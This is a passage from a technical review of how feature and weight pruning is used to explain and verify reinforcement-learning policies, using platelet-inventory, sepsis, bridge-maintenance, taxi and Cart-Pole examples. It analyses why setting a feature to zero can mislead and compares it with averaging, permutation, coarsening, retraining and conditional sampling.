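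Nearly every state of the model represents a group of similar patients, and the network receives the group's averages for 47 features, including age, blood pressure, blood chemistry, organ failure scores, and earlier treatment. The original policy already reaches all 717 states, so pruning can only change how often patients pass through each one. In the platelet model, by contrast, a pruned policy could enter any of more than a million states that the original never visits.

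Removing input_4hourly, the total amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, lowered the survival probability more than removing any other feature. Gross's paper shows the size of this drop, and the effects of removing the other 46 features, only in a bar chart.

Permutation ranking gave a similar result. Gross found that input_4hourly ranked first in 93.4% of states, or about 670 of the 717. The agreement adds some support because permutation, unlike pruning, leaves the network's weights intact. However, the percentage counts every state equally, no matter how many patients pass through it. Gross also computed a probability of 1 that a patient reaches at least one state where input_4hourly ranks first, but that adds little when it ranks first in more than nine in ten states.

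Gross interprets the policy as following a dosing heuristic that continues or adjusts the dose based on how much fluid the patient has just received, without responding much to the patient's condition. He warns that such a policy could fail if past doses and the patient's condition are correlated differently than in the model. He also suggests that the finding could guide retraining with a different loss function.

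His wording becomes stronger as the paper goes on. In the results, he writes that the policy "may have learned" this heuristic, and in the discussion, that it has learned it. In a summary, he writes that the policy relies almost entirely on prior dosing. Ranking first doesn't show that the policy relies almost entirely on a feature. If exchanging the fluid values changed the treatment in 60% of trials and exchanging blood pressure changed it in 55%, fluid would rank first even though the policy used both.

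The policy's optimal survival probability also makes a crude rule less likely. The inputs the network uses are enough to select an optimal treatment in practically every group of patients, and that treatment includes a dose of blood-pressure drugs, which the previous amount of fluid does not directly determine. Comparing the chosen fluid dose with the previous one in each state would test the rule more directly. Gross reports how often the policy selects certain treatments (no treatment in 32.4% of states, the maximum fluid dose without blood-pressure drugs in 20.4%), but not how those choices relate to the previous fluid dose.

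### One trained network per case

Gross's bridge study from March 2026 resembles these experiments in some ways, but Gross made features coarser instead of removing them, by replacing exact values with one representative value for each range. He also ranked the features by how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in them. The policy gave much more weight to the first of the three bridges than to the other two.

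Gross is an author of all three pruning studies, and all of them use COOL-MC, so an error in the tool could affect every result. He presents the two 2026 papers as demonstrations of what the tool can do, and in each he analyses a single trained policy. The 2024 paper also uses one policy per environment. Its only reported repetition is the sample of ten for random pruning, which varies which weights are removed from a trained network but not the training.

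None of the three papers reports retraining a network from different random starting weights and repeating the feature removals. Two equally safe networks can use different features. For example, one taxi policy might rely on the fuel level while another avoids running out by taking short routes. The large effect of x₅ may therefore be typical of policies trained on the platelet model or peculiar to this one. Training ten platelet networks and removing x₅ from each would help to tell which. The chains have about five thousand states, so verification should take little compute if the pruned policies don't reach many more.

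## Removing connections in rounds

Researchers can use iterative pruning to test how few features are enough to keep the platelet policy safe. They remove weights from the network in rounds and measure safety after each one, until a further cut would make the policy too dangerous. Then they check which features still have weights. Removing only one feature can't answer this question because the other seven stay in place.

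### The loop

The researcher first verifies the trained policy, which gives the safety measurement m, and chooses a fraction p and a tolerance ε. If m is the probability of an accident, each round has five steps:

1. Give every remaining weight a score, such as its absolute value.
2. Set the fraction p with the lowest scores to zero.
3. Build the induced Markov chain of the pruned policy and compute its measurement m̂.
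4. If m̂ ≤ m + ε, keep the cut and start the next round.
5. Otherwise, undo the cut. Then either stop or try again with other weights or a smaller p.

After n accepted rounds, a share (1 − p)ⁿ of the weights remains, so the sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds remove 89% of the original weights. In the platelet network's first layer, that would leave about 220 of the 2,048 weights.

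Step 4 compares m̂ with the original measurement because comparing it with the previous round would let small losses add up. With a tolerance of 0.002 per round, ten rounds could raise the platelet policy's stockout probability from 0.029 to 0.049 without any round failing the check.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) also removes a constant fraction of the remaining weights each round, and notes that this can lose less accuracy than a single large cut. With magnitude pruning, that advantage depends on retraining between rounds. Without retraining, the remaining weights keep the same ranking, so two rounds of 20% remove the same weights as one cut of 36%. The rounds then only help to show where to stop and which cuts must be undone.

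To find which features the result depends on, the researcher looks at the columns of the first weight matrix. If a feature's column is empty, the pruned policy stays within the tolerance without that feature. A column is unlikely to become empty by accident at moderate sparsity. If ten rounds removed 89% of the platelet network's first-layer weights at random, the chance that a given feature would lose all 256 of its weights would be less than one in a trillion. But at 99% sparsity, about 20 weights remain across eight features, and random removal would empty at least one column nearly half the time.

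A column that still has weights is weaker evidence. Those weights scored higher than the ones the loop removed, but safety may not depend on them. If two features carry the same information, the order of removal may also determine which one keeps its weights.

### Why a small weight can matter

In the earlier example, magnitude pruning gave misleading results because a stock count and a flag had different ranges. A researcher can easily fix this by scaling all inputs to the same range before training. Differences in scale between layers are harder to remove.

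Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), as their nonlinearity. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, describe a symmetry of such networks. Take a neuron with incoming weights u, an outgoing weight v and no bias. Its contribution to the output for an input x is

v · max(0, u · x).

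For any λ > 0, replacing u with λu and v with v/λ leaves this contribution unchanged.

Suppose a small taxi network has two hidden neurons. Neuron A takes only the fuel level as input, with an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10. Neuron B takes only the taxi's position, and both of its weights are 1. If magnitude pruning removes the smaller of the two first-layer weights, the network loses its fuel input. If we instead multiply A's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100 before pruning, they become 10 and 0.1. The network still computes the same function, but magnitude pruning now removes the position input.

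One solution is to score whole paths through the network instead of single weights. Gonon and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. In the example, both products are 1 before and after the change of scale, so neither feature ranks above the other.

Scores based on neuron activity can have the same problem. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that if neurons are scored by the variance of their activations, rescaling can put them in any order, provided that every neuron's activation varies. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the neuron's outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling doesn't change.

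Ordinary training is unlikely to make otherwise similar neurons differ by a factor of 100. But the experiments by Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler described below suggest that much smaller differences, present before training, can change which features survive pruning.

### Gradients and relevance

A gradient score estimates how much an output or a training loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Second-order methods also account for the curvature of the loss. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) uses this approach to calculate, before deployment, how much a controller can be pruned without exceeding a given limit on its control error. Relevance propagation instead distributes an output score backwards through the network. Gross and Spieker cite a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues that prunes reinforcement learning policies in this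 way.

Research on language models provides some evidence that gradients are better than size. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares ways of selecting a small set of internal features that can explain a model's output. Selecting features by gradient-based scores consistently gave better results than selecting them by how strongly they were active. These networks are far larger than the taxi or platelet policies, and the test measured fidelity to the model's output, so the result may not hold for accident probabilities.

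For a deterministic policy, the gradient of the safety measurement is usually zero, because a tiny change in one weight rarely changes which action has the highest score. A researcher therefore has to use the gradient of something smoother, such as the action scores. A weight that affects a harmless choice between two routes could then rank as high as one that prevents a collision.

### How far the taxi network could be cut

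Gross and Spieker compared magnitude pruning with random pruning by removing a growing share of the taxi network's first-layer weights and computing the probabilities of three events. The probabilities declined faster under random pruning, which they attribute to the loss of crucial connections. Small weights seem to have mattered less than average in this network, despite the theoretical problems with magnitude pruning.

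They then pruned each layer separately, using two queries: the probability that the taxi finishes two jobs, and the probability that it picks up a passenger before it visits a gas station. No layer was consistently the most sensitive. This limits what we can learn from the surviving inputs, because a weight in a later layer usually combines information from many features, and removing it can make the taxi less safe without showing that any particular input matters.

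The probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly with about 42% of the first layer removed. Gross and Spieker take this as a sign that pruning could improve safety. But they report a probability of 1 for the unpruned taxi, which leaves no room for an increase. If both figures describe the same network, the probability must have dropped at a smaller cut and then risen again. In that case, a loop that stops at the first failed round might never reach the better result at 42%.

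All of these experiments sweep over the pruned fraction. The paper mentions repeated pruning only briefly and does not test a loop that restores weights when pruning them fails. For magnitude pruning without retraining, a sweep and a simple loop remove weights in the same order, so the sweep shows where the loop would stop. It does not show whether trying other weights after a failure would leave a smaller network.

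### Cutting first and repairing afterwards

A different approach is to prune heavily and then restore the weights that safety requires. In *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) begin with a single cut that removes the k% of weights with the lowest activation. They reduce k until the pruned policy's average reward over 100 runs reaches a chosen threshold.

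They then look for unsafe runs with Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. They trace each unsafe run back to the last state from which the original policy could still have avoided the failure. They then compute the gradient, with respect to every weight, of the difference between the two policies' actions in that state. In each layer, they restore the original values of the weights with the largest gradients, increasing the number of restored weights until none of the unsafe runs fails.

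The main example is Cart-Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The safety requirements limit the cart's position to between −2.4 and 2.4 and its momentum to between −2 and 2, and set a condition on the pole's angle. With 95% of its weights removed, the network still reached the reward threshold, but testing found 37 unsafe runs. Restoring about 0.4% of the original weights was enough to repair the network, leaving 94.6% at zero. The final network had 39.48% of its weights at zero for Lunar-Lander, a landing task, and 42.35% for Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot.

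The Cart-Pole result is a good argument against using reward as the only stopping test, since a loop with that test would have accepted a policy with at least 37 ways to fail. The restored weights might also serve as an explanation because they are enough to correct the failures, but other weights might have corrected them too. The abstract also doesn't list the inputs that the restored weights connect to.

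Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues name formal verification as the next step. The same three researchers took that step in PRUVER, also published in 2023, which uses verification to guide pruning. Gross and Spieker describe PRUVER's focus as reachability, meaning which states a system can get into, whereas VERINTER computes probabilities for more complex PCTL queries. In *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024), part of the group moved from pruning to distillation, training several small networks to reproduce a large policy's behaviour. Existing verification tools can check the small networks.

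### Which inputs survive retraining

The most detailed feature explanations from iterative pruning come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could perform similarly if trained on its own. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these smaller networks in policies for games and simulated robots. In each round, they trained the network, removed the 20% of its weights with the smallest magnitudes across all layers, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values for the next round.

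One experiment tested whether it matters which connections survive, or only what their starting values are. Fully connected networks learned almost as well after the starting values were shuffled among the surviving connections. Also shuffling which connections survived usually made performance fall much earlier in pruning. The pattern of connections therefore seems to contain useful information about the task, and its first layer shows which inputs remain.

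| Task | Inputs that remain |
|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | the pole's angle and angular velocity |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | the angular velocities of both links |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 11 of 22 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 22 of 28 |
| Space Invaders, enemy bullets | positions one step from the agent |

Vischer and colleagues also trained new, unpruned networks on only the surviving inputs. In a maze game, these networks learned as quickly as networks with all 1,200 inputs. Training also succeeded in Cart-Pole and Acrobot with the two inputs that remained in each. These results are good evidence that the surviving inputs are sufficient to learn the task, but weaker evidence about which inputs the first trained network used, because every round of retraining produces a new policy.

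It also provides little information about safety. In Cart-Pole, the procedure removed the cart's position and velocity, the quantities that Gangopadhyay and colleagues restrict in two of their requirements. Vischer and colleagues explain the removal by Newton's laws, which are the same in every frame of reference that moves at a constant speed. A pole therefore balances the same way on a stationary cart as on one rolling steadily. But a speed limit does not have this symmetry. A policy without the cart's velocity as an input can balance the pole well but cannot directly detect when the cart is moving too fast.

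Some of the removed inputs may have carried no information. In the maze game, every input removed from the enemy map represents a place enemies cannot enter. These inputs are always zero, so training never changes their weights, which keep their small starting values while others grow. Magnitude pruning can find such inputs easily, but they are uninformative because of the environment and would be so for any policy.

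The starting weights can also affect which features appear to matter. Kaiming initialization, a common method, gives a layer smaller starting weights the more inputs it has. A layer with four inputs starts with weights about eight times as large as those of a layer with 256. Pruning across all layers therefore tends to spare a small input layer and cut a large one heavily. Vischer and colleagues found that dividing the input layer's starting weights by ten let the procedure reliably identify the relevant Cart-Pole and Acrobot inputs within a few rounds. Dividing by too large a number made pruning too aggressive.

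### Inputs that are known to be useless

These explanations are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features a policy needs. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by adding inputs that contained only random noise. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 real inputs, and at a noise level of 90% the network also receives 153 useless ones.

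Their method keeps 80% of the input layer's weights at zero throughout training. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the 5% of existing connections with the smallest magnitudes and adds the same number at random positions. Connections gradually concentrated on the real inputs, although the method has no information about which inputs are real. In three of the four environments, the resulting agents still performed well when 98% of the inputs were noise, while standard networks could not learn a good policy. In the fourth, Humanoid, which has 376 real inputs, the method performed poorly at the highest noise levels.

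This is a harder test than the maze because the noise inputs vary all the time, unlike the maze's unreachable places. The result supports the idea that magnitude can separate useful inputs from useless ones when pruning happens during training. It does not show that magnitude can rank the 17 real inputs, or that pruning a finished network would work as well.

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *RLx2*, saw a similar concentration without adding noise. Their method also removes small weights during training, but adds new ones where the gradient is largest. In a version of Ant with 111 inputs, almost no connections remained for inputs 28 to 111, which Tan and colleagues call redundant. An input that was always zero would produce the same pattern, because the gradient for its weights would be zero, leaving no basis for reconnecting it.

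More recent work gives further reasons to be cautious about treating the surviving network as special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, training a random subset of the weights is reliably enough, as long as the subset is not too small. Those models were extensively pretrained, so the finding may not apply to a taxi policy trained from scratch, but it shows that more than one subset can succeed. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that networks that learned to play Pong used only one to three active neurons in one layer, without any pruning, and interprets these small sets as minimal representations of the task. However, each neuron is still connected to all 3,136 outputs of the previous layer, so a network with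 few active neurons may still depend on many inputs.

### Reward or safety as the stopping test

The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects which features survive.

| Study | Score for removal | Where | Retraining | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker | magnitude or random | one layer at a time | none | probability of an event |
| Gangopadhyay and colleagues | activation | whole network | none, but restores weights | reward, then a search for unsafe runs |
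| Vischer and colleagues | magnitude | all layers together | from the starting values, every round | average reward |
| Grooten and colleagues | magnitude | input layer | pruning takes place during training | none, fixed schedule |

None of these papers both uses a safety probability to decide when to stop pruning and lists the features that survive. Gross and Spieker compute the probability, but they report the results of weight pruning only as curves. Vischer and colleagues list the features but use reward to decide when to stop. The Cart-Pole example suggests that stopping based on reward could leave quite a different list of features from stopping based on safety.

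The choice between a fixed schedule and a stopping test can also matter. *GST* (2021) prunes networks during training and pauses whenever the reward indicates that further cuts would do harm. It removed 49.1% of the weights on average for HalfCheetah and 25.0% for Humanoid. A fixed schedule with the same final compression reduced the reward slightly for HalfCheetah and greatly for Humanoid, because it kept cutting while training was unstable. With a fixed schedule, a researcher might blame the missing features for a failure caused by cutting at the wrong time.

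Retraining can hide the opposite problem, that pruning removed something the original policy relied on. *SPAR* (2026) prunes large robot policies, retrains them on examples, and then uses reinforcement learning to recover lost performance, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This makes sense for compression, where only the final performance counts, but it could be misleading as an explanation of the original policy. If a robot stops using a distance sensor after pruning and learns during recovery to judge distance from its camera, its success rate might return to the original level even though the original policy relied on the sensor.

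## What it means to set a feature to zero

The network's first layer adds up contributions from all the features, and pruning a feature makes its contribution 0 in every state. The network then behaves exactly as if the feature itself were always 0, which is an ordinary reading and not a missing input. Feature pruning involves no retraining, so the network cannot learn to compensate, but pruning still may not be a fair test of what the original policy relied on.

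### Removing the weights or changing the input

Let w₁, …, w_d be the columns of the first weight matrix, one per feature. For an observation o, the first layer computes

W⁽¹⁾o + b⁽¹⁾ = o₁w₁ + o₂w₂ + … + o_d w_d + b⁽¹⁾

and then applies the nonlinearity. Pruning feature i replaces wᵢ with a column of zeros, so the term oᵢwᵢ disappears. Leaving the weights alone and setting oᵢ to 0 makes the same term disappear. The first layer's output is therefore identical in both cases, and so is everything the later layers compute from it. If g is the original network and ĝ the pruned one, then for every observation

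ĝ(o) = g(o with oᵢ = 0).

This holds exactly for any network in which a feature enters only through its first-layer weights. Gross mentions this in passing in the platelet study, describing pruning as setting features "to a constant input of zero".

A driver whose sensor fails may notice and slow down, but the pruned network has no input that stands for "unknown". In the example of the vehicle with one sensor, it receives the reading "clear" at every step, even when an obstacle is ahead.

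The equation also implies that if pruning changes the safety measurement, the original network must choose a different action for some observation when the feature's value changes to 0, so its decisions depend on that feature in some way. If the measurement stays the same, the pruned policy achieves it without using the feature, but the original policy may still depend on the feature. Gross and Spieker rule out this possibility when they conclude from an unchanged probability that a feature does not influence safety, and a small change to the vehicle shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

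### The same sensor with the labels swapped

The vehicle's sensor reads o = 1 for an obstacle and o = 0 for a clear road, and the vehicle brakes when 2o − 1 is positive. Suppose that another manufacturer sells the same sensor with the opposite convention, c = 1 − o, so that 1 now means "clear". Substituting o = 1 − c into the braking score gives

2(1 − c) − 1 = 1 − 2c.

A network with a weight of −2 and a bias of 1 computes this score. The sensor provides the same information and the network brakes and moves in the same situations as before, so the collision probability is still 0 and the vehicle still finishes the road with probability 1.

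Pruning c leaves a braking score of 1 in every state, so the vehicle always brakes and never leaves its starting position. It cannot collide, because only moving can cause a collision. Pruning c does not change the collision probability, whereas pruning the original sensor changed it by 0.488. Someone who looked only at collisions would conclude that the sensor plays no part in avoiding them, although it is the vehicle's only input.

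A query about the probability of finishing, which drops from 1 to 0, would reveal the problem. But the result of any single query can depend on the choice of labels. For example, pruning o does not change the probability of finishing within three actions, while pruning c lowers it from 0.512 to 0.

The same thing can happen with any feature whose zero point is a matter of convention. Let f be a feature and f′ = αf + β a recoded version of it, with α ≠ 0. A network can absorb the change by dividing the feature's weights by α and adjusting the biases, after which it computes the same function as before. Pruning f′ is then equivalent to giving the original network the value

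f = −β/α.

With α = −1 and β = 1, this gives o = 1, the permanent obstacle. A pure change of units has β = 0 and makes no difference to an already trained network, since zero metres is also zero feet. Shifting the zero point does matter, because pruning a thermometer input fixes the temperature the network receives at 0 °C if the thermometer reports Celsius and at about −18 °C if it reports Fahrenheit.

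### What zero stands for in the published models

In the platelet and bridge models, 0 has a definite and sometimes drastic meaning.

| Model | Feature | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets | x₅ | no fresh units in stock |
| Platelets | d | Monday |
| Platelets | ph (phase of the day) | time to place an order |
| Bridges | cond_b1 | bridge 1 has failed |
| Bridges | cycle_year | first year of the budget cycle |
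| Bridges | init_done | the first step has not happened yet |

Pruning the weekday feature gives the platelet network Monday's input every day. This may explain the slight fall in stockouts better than the "decision noise" that Gross suggests. Stock is probably low on Monday mornings because the last delivery arrived on Saturday. A network that has learned to place large orders on Mondays might then place them every working day.

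Pruning the phase feature, by contrast, could not change any order, because the feature is already 0 whenever the policy has a choice. If Gross had numbered the two phases the other way round, the feature would be 1 at every ordering decision, and its weights would act like an extra bias. Pruning would remove that bias and might change many orders, even though a constant feature carries no information about stock or demand.

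In the bridge model, the flag init_done is true from the second step onwards, and pruning would set it to false for the whole 20 years. Any resulting rise in failures would come from giving the network an observation that never occurs after the start, rather than from removing information about the bridges. Similarly, pruning the condition of bridge 1 would give the network the reading of a failed bridge. The model ends when a bridge fails, so the network never normally has to act on that reading, and its training gives no reason to expect a sensible response.

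One experiment in Gross's bridge study comes very close to pruning a feature. The three bridges share a maintenance budget of 10 units, which refills every four years. To test whether the policy uses the position in this cycle, Gross fixed cycle_year at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and computed the probability that the budget ever runs out. With the true values of cycle_year, that probability is 1.17 × 10⁻⁶.

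| Value given to the network | Probability of an empty budget | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | −88% |
| 1 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁶ | +27% |
| 2 | 4.89 × 10⁻⁶ | +318% |
| 3 | 4.16 × 10⁻⁷ | −64% |

If the raw year number goes into the network, feature pruning would produce the row for 0. That result would suggest that the policy is more careful with money without this feature. Replacing the feature with 2 would suggest the opposite. All of these probabilities are far smaller than the margin of 0.0001 that Gross allows for numerical error elsewhere, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But the experiment shows that the replacement value can determine even the sign of an effect.

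A larger effect comes from the feature that counts the years from 0 to 20. Gross replaced each year with the corresponding year of the last budget cycle, so year 1 became year 17. This raised the probability that a bridge fails from 0.0355 to 0.0754. He reports that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. Zero belongs to the first cycle, so pruning this feature might have shown little or no effect, even though the policy maintains the bridges much less effectively when its input is a late year.

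Here Gross chose the replacement values to test his suspicion that the policy saves on maintenance near the end because the model does not count failures after year 20. That makes the result easier to interpret than an ordinary pruning result, but he needed a suspicion to begin with, while pruning is meant to find important features without one.

Trying every possible value would work without a prior suspicion, but it can be slow. Each of the four runs with a fixed cycle_year took 30 to 43 minutes, compared with about a minute for the original policy, and a stock count in the platelet model has 31 possible values to try.

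### Why the platelet policy ran out of stock

Removing x₅ made platelet stockouts more than eleven times as likely, and removing x₄ made them nearly ten times as likely. The equation makes this harder to understand. With x₅ at 0, the blood bank appears to have less stock than it has, so a sensible policy should order more, which should make stockouts rarer.

Gross interprets the increase as evidence that the policy relies on information about fresh stock to prevent shortages. The policy's orders clearly depend on x₅, but that alone does not explain why they would be too low rather than too high.

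One possible explanation is that the orders became too large. The model forbids orders that would take the stock above 30 units. Under Gross's alphabetical rule for unavailable actions, COOL-MC would replace such an order with no order.

Suppose the original policy always orders enough to bring the stock up to 25 units. On a Tuesday morning, the blood bank has 18 units, of which 12 arrived overnight. The original network orders 7. The network without x₅ receives a total of only 6 and selects an order of 19, which would bring the stock to 37. That action is unavailable, so the tool orders nothing. On Wednesday morning there are no fresh units, so both networks receive the same observation and the order goes through. The problem returns on Thursday. The blood bank would receive a delivery only every other day, and the stock could run out on mornings when the original policy always had new units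 arriving.

This is only a hypothesis. The real policy may not order up to a fixed level, and the platelet paper is inconsistent about the rules. Its background section assumes that every action is available in every state, but its model description restricts the orders. The paper also doesn't state what happens when the policy chooses an unavailable action. But the bridge study describes the same alphabetical rule, and the two studies share a code repository, so the rule probably applied in the platelet study too.

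Another explanation doesn't depend on this rule. If the trained policy orders on almost every weekday, x₅ is rarely 0 on a Wednesday, and a Wednesday with no fresh units but plenty of two-day-old ones would have been rare in training. The network's output for such an observation could be almost anything, including a very small order. In that case, the rise in stockouts would show how the policy extrapolates to unfamiliar situations rather than how it avoids shortages in familiar ones.

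Two simple checks could separate these explanations. COOL-MC could count the states in which the pruned network selects an unavailable order, or it could reduce each oversized order to the largest one that fits. If the second change lowered the stockout probability from one in three to about 3%, the rule was responsible, but if the probability didn't change, the network itself must be ordering too little. The platelet study reports neither check.

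The paper's transition rules do not mention resetting pend after delivery, so it is also unclear whether pend is 0 or a copy of x₅ when the policy places an order. If it is a copy, pruning x₅ would produce a contradictory observation in which 12 units were on order the day before but the store has no fresh units.

### Millilitres and the sepsis policy

For the sepsis policy, it is unclear what zero means. The patient groups come from the benchmark *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which includes a table of each group's average for each of the 47 features. These averages are in a "normalized feature space". Normalizing usually means putting features on comparable ranges, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Gross describes the network's inputs as the groups' averages but does not specify whether they are normalized or in clinical units.

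If the input values were standardized, pruning input_4hourly made every patient appear to have received an average amount of fluid. If the values were in millilitres, it made every patient appear to have received none. Pruning other features in clinical units would produce some impossible patients, for example with an age or blood pressure of 0.

The units of the clinical measurements would also affect the ranking. Setting feature i to 0 changes the input of neuron j by −Wⱼᵢoᵢ. With a weight of 0.01, removing a fluid total of 500 millilitres changes the neuron's input by 5, while removing a potassium level of 4 changes it by 0.04. Training could compensate by shrinking the weights on fluid, but a network usually starts with weights of similar size for all inputs, so the feature with the largest numbers starts out with the largest effect.

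Agreement with the permutation ranking would not rule this out. Swapping a fluid total of 500 for one of 50 also shifts the network far more than swapping a potassium level of 4 for one of 4.5, so both methods could rank fluid first because of the unit it is measured in.

Such a ranking would still be true of the trained network, which would respond strongly to the fluid input. But it would undermine Gross's explanation that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose. The network might instead use the fluid total to identify groups of patients. There are only about 700 groups, nearly all with a different average fluid total, and the network only needs to tell them apart to imitate the optimal policy. A feature with a wide range of values would make that easier, whatever it measured. Training the same network with fluid in litres, or with all features standardized,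 would show whether input_4hourly stays at the top.

The alphabetical rule probably did not affect this study, because the benchmark allows every treatment in every state, but a milder rule for rare treatments could have. When doctors had given a treatment to a group of patients fewer than about 20 times, Choudhary and colleagues considered the data too sparse to estimate its outcome, so they assigned it the average outcome of the treatments with enough data. A pruned network that prescribed a dangerous dose to patients who almost never received it would therefore do no worse in the model than one that chose at random among the common treatments, so the drop in survival after pruning could greatly understate the danger of the altered policy.

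### Averages and random values

The easiest alternative to zero is the feature's average value. The researcher sets column i to zero as before, then adds the average times wᵢ to the biases. This solves the problem of the swapped labels because the averages of o and c, 0.2 and 0.8, both give a braking score of −0.6. Under either convention, the vehicle always moves and collides with probability 0.488. If a network's inputs are already standardized, their averages are 0, so ordinary pruning does the same thing.

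But an average is still a single constant, and it may not be a value the feature can take. The obstacle sensor reads either 0 or 1, never 0.2. The conclusion can also change with how often obstacles appear. If they appeared 60% of the time, the average reading would be 0.6 and the braking score 0.2, so the vehicle would always brake and the sensor would again seem irrelevant to collisions. For the platelet policy, the average weekday is 3, so the policy would treat every day as Thursday.

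Permutation, which the platelet and sepsis studies use for their rankings, shuffles a feature's real values instead of setting them to zero. This keeps how often each value occurs but breaks each value's connection with the true situation. The result does not depend on how the feature is coded, because every recoded value still stands for the same situation. Gross uses permutation only to count how often the selected action changes. A changed action can be harmless, so the count does not measure safety.

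A researcher could verify the safety of a policy with a randomly drawn feature by averaging over the draws. If P(v) is the share of observations in which feature i has the value v, the transition probabilities become

Tr′(s, s′) = Σᵥ P(v) · Tr(s, π(o with oᵢ = v), s′),

where o is the observation in state s. The chain is larger because different draws can lead to different actions, as with the stochastic policies discussed earlier.

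For the vehicle, a random reading makes the network brake 20% of the time, regardless of what is on the road. This braking only delays the next move, and each move still meets an obstacle with probability 0.2, so the collision probability is again 0.488. The table compares all the replacements.

| Reading given to the network | Collides | Finishes | Finishes within three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
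| true reading | 0 | 1 | 0.512 |
| always "clear" (pruning o) | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| always "obstacle" (pruning c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| random | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.262 |

Only the random reading shows an effect on all three queries, because under it the vehicle sometimes brakes unnecessarily and sometimes drives into an obstacle.

When a state has more than one feature, replacing one with a random value can produce an unrealistic combination, even if each value is realistic on its own. For example, a shuffled x₅ could put 12 fresh units in the store on a Monday, although the blood bank never orders on a Sunday, or raise the apparent stock above the limit of 30. The network's output for such a combination may be as arbitrary as its output for an inappropriate zero.

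### Blurring a feature instead of removing it

Coarsening is a milder intervention. In the bridge study, Gross applied it to the condition of bridge 1, which is graded from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). He replaced grades 0 to 3 with 2, grades 4 to 6 with 5, and grades 7 to 9 with 7. The probability that any bridge fails within 20 years barely changed, going from 0.03547 to 0.03542.

When influence is measured by the network's gradients, however, averaged over all reachable states, the condition of bridge 1 has the third strongest influence of the seven features, ahead of the conditions of the other two bridges. The two results are compatible because a gradient measures the effect on the network's output, which can shift without changing the selected action. Even a changed action, such as a minor repair a year early, may not make a failure more likely. The gradient also covers changes that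 never occur. The flag init_done never changes after the first step, yet its average gradient is 0.636, not far below the 0.882 of bridge 3's condition.

Coarsening avoids most of the problems with zero. The replacement grade is never more than two away from the true one, so the observation remains realistic, and an inspector might really provide such vague information. However, the experiment then shows only that the policy does not need the exact grade of bridge 1 to keep the failure probability where it is. The policy may still depend heavily on whether the bridge is in good or poor condition.

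Representing grades 7 to 9 as 7 makes bridges graded 8 or 9 look slightly worse than they are. This could lead to more maintenance, which might explain why the probability went down rather than up. Using 9 instead would test this.

Gross also suggests that the ten-grade scale could be reduced to three or five levels without measurable loss of safety. But he blurred only bridge 1, and the query counts a failure of any of the three bridges. If bridge 3 causes most of the failures, even a large error about bridge 1 would barely change the result. That is quite possible, since the condition of bridge 3 ranked only sixth of seven in states where bridge 3 was the one in poor condition. The study does not break down the failures by bridge.

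### Retraining without the feature

Researchers can avoid giving the policy unfamiliar observations by removing the feature and training a new policy from the start. This approach is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in research on image classifiers. Any loss of safety then can't be due to zero being an unsuitable value for the feature.

However, the result describes the task more than the original policy. A vehicle that learned to drive without its sensor could only move in every state or brake in every state, depending on the reward. Its collision probability would be either 0.488 or 0, and neither number would show how the original vehicle used its sensor. If a retrained platelet policy avoided stockouts without x₅, it would prove that a policy can do without that information, but the original policy could still depend on it completely. Retraining also adds chance differences between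 training runs and takes a lot of computation. Retraining once without each of the eight platelet features would take 200,000 episodes.

### Values that fit the other features

The last alternative, conditional sampling, keeps the original network and draws the missing feature from the values that occur together with the other features. This avoids impossible combinations. On a Monday, for example, x₅ would always be 0.

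Drawing a replacement value for a feature based on the other features normally requires a statistical model of how they are related, which can be difficult to build. For a verified policy, the induced Markov chain already contains the necessary information. A researcher could group the platelet policy's 5,209 reachable states by the values of the other seven features and calculate how often each value of x₅ occurs in each group. This works only while the altered policy stays within those states, because the original chain has no x₅ values for new combinations of the other features.

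A more fundamental problem arises when the other features determine the missing one. If pend is a copy of x₅ at ordering time, sampling x₅ to match pend always returns the true value. No order changes, so the effect is 0, even if the network's weights on x₅ are large and those on pend are 0. The sepsis model would be an extreme case, because almost certainly no two of its patient groups have the same other 46 averages. Each group would get back its own true value for any feature a researcher removed, so all 47 features would have an effect of 0, including the one the network uses most.

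## Redundant features and the order of removal

Conditional sampling fails when features duplicate one another, and ordinary pruning also has trouble with duplicates. If a network can get the same information from two inputs, removing either one alone may change nothing. Removing features one at a time would then make both inputs seem unimportant.

### Two sensors for one obstacle

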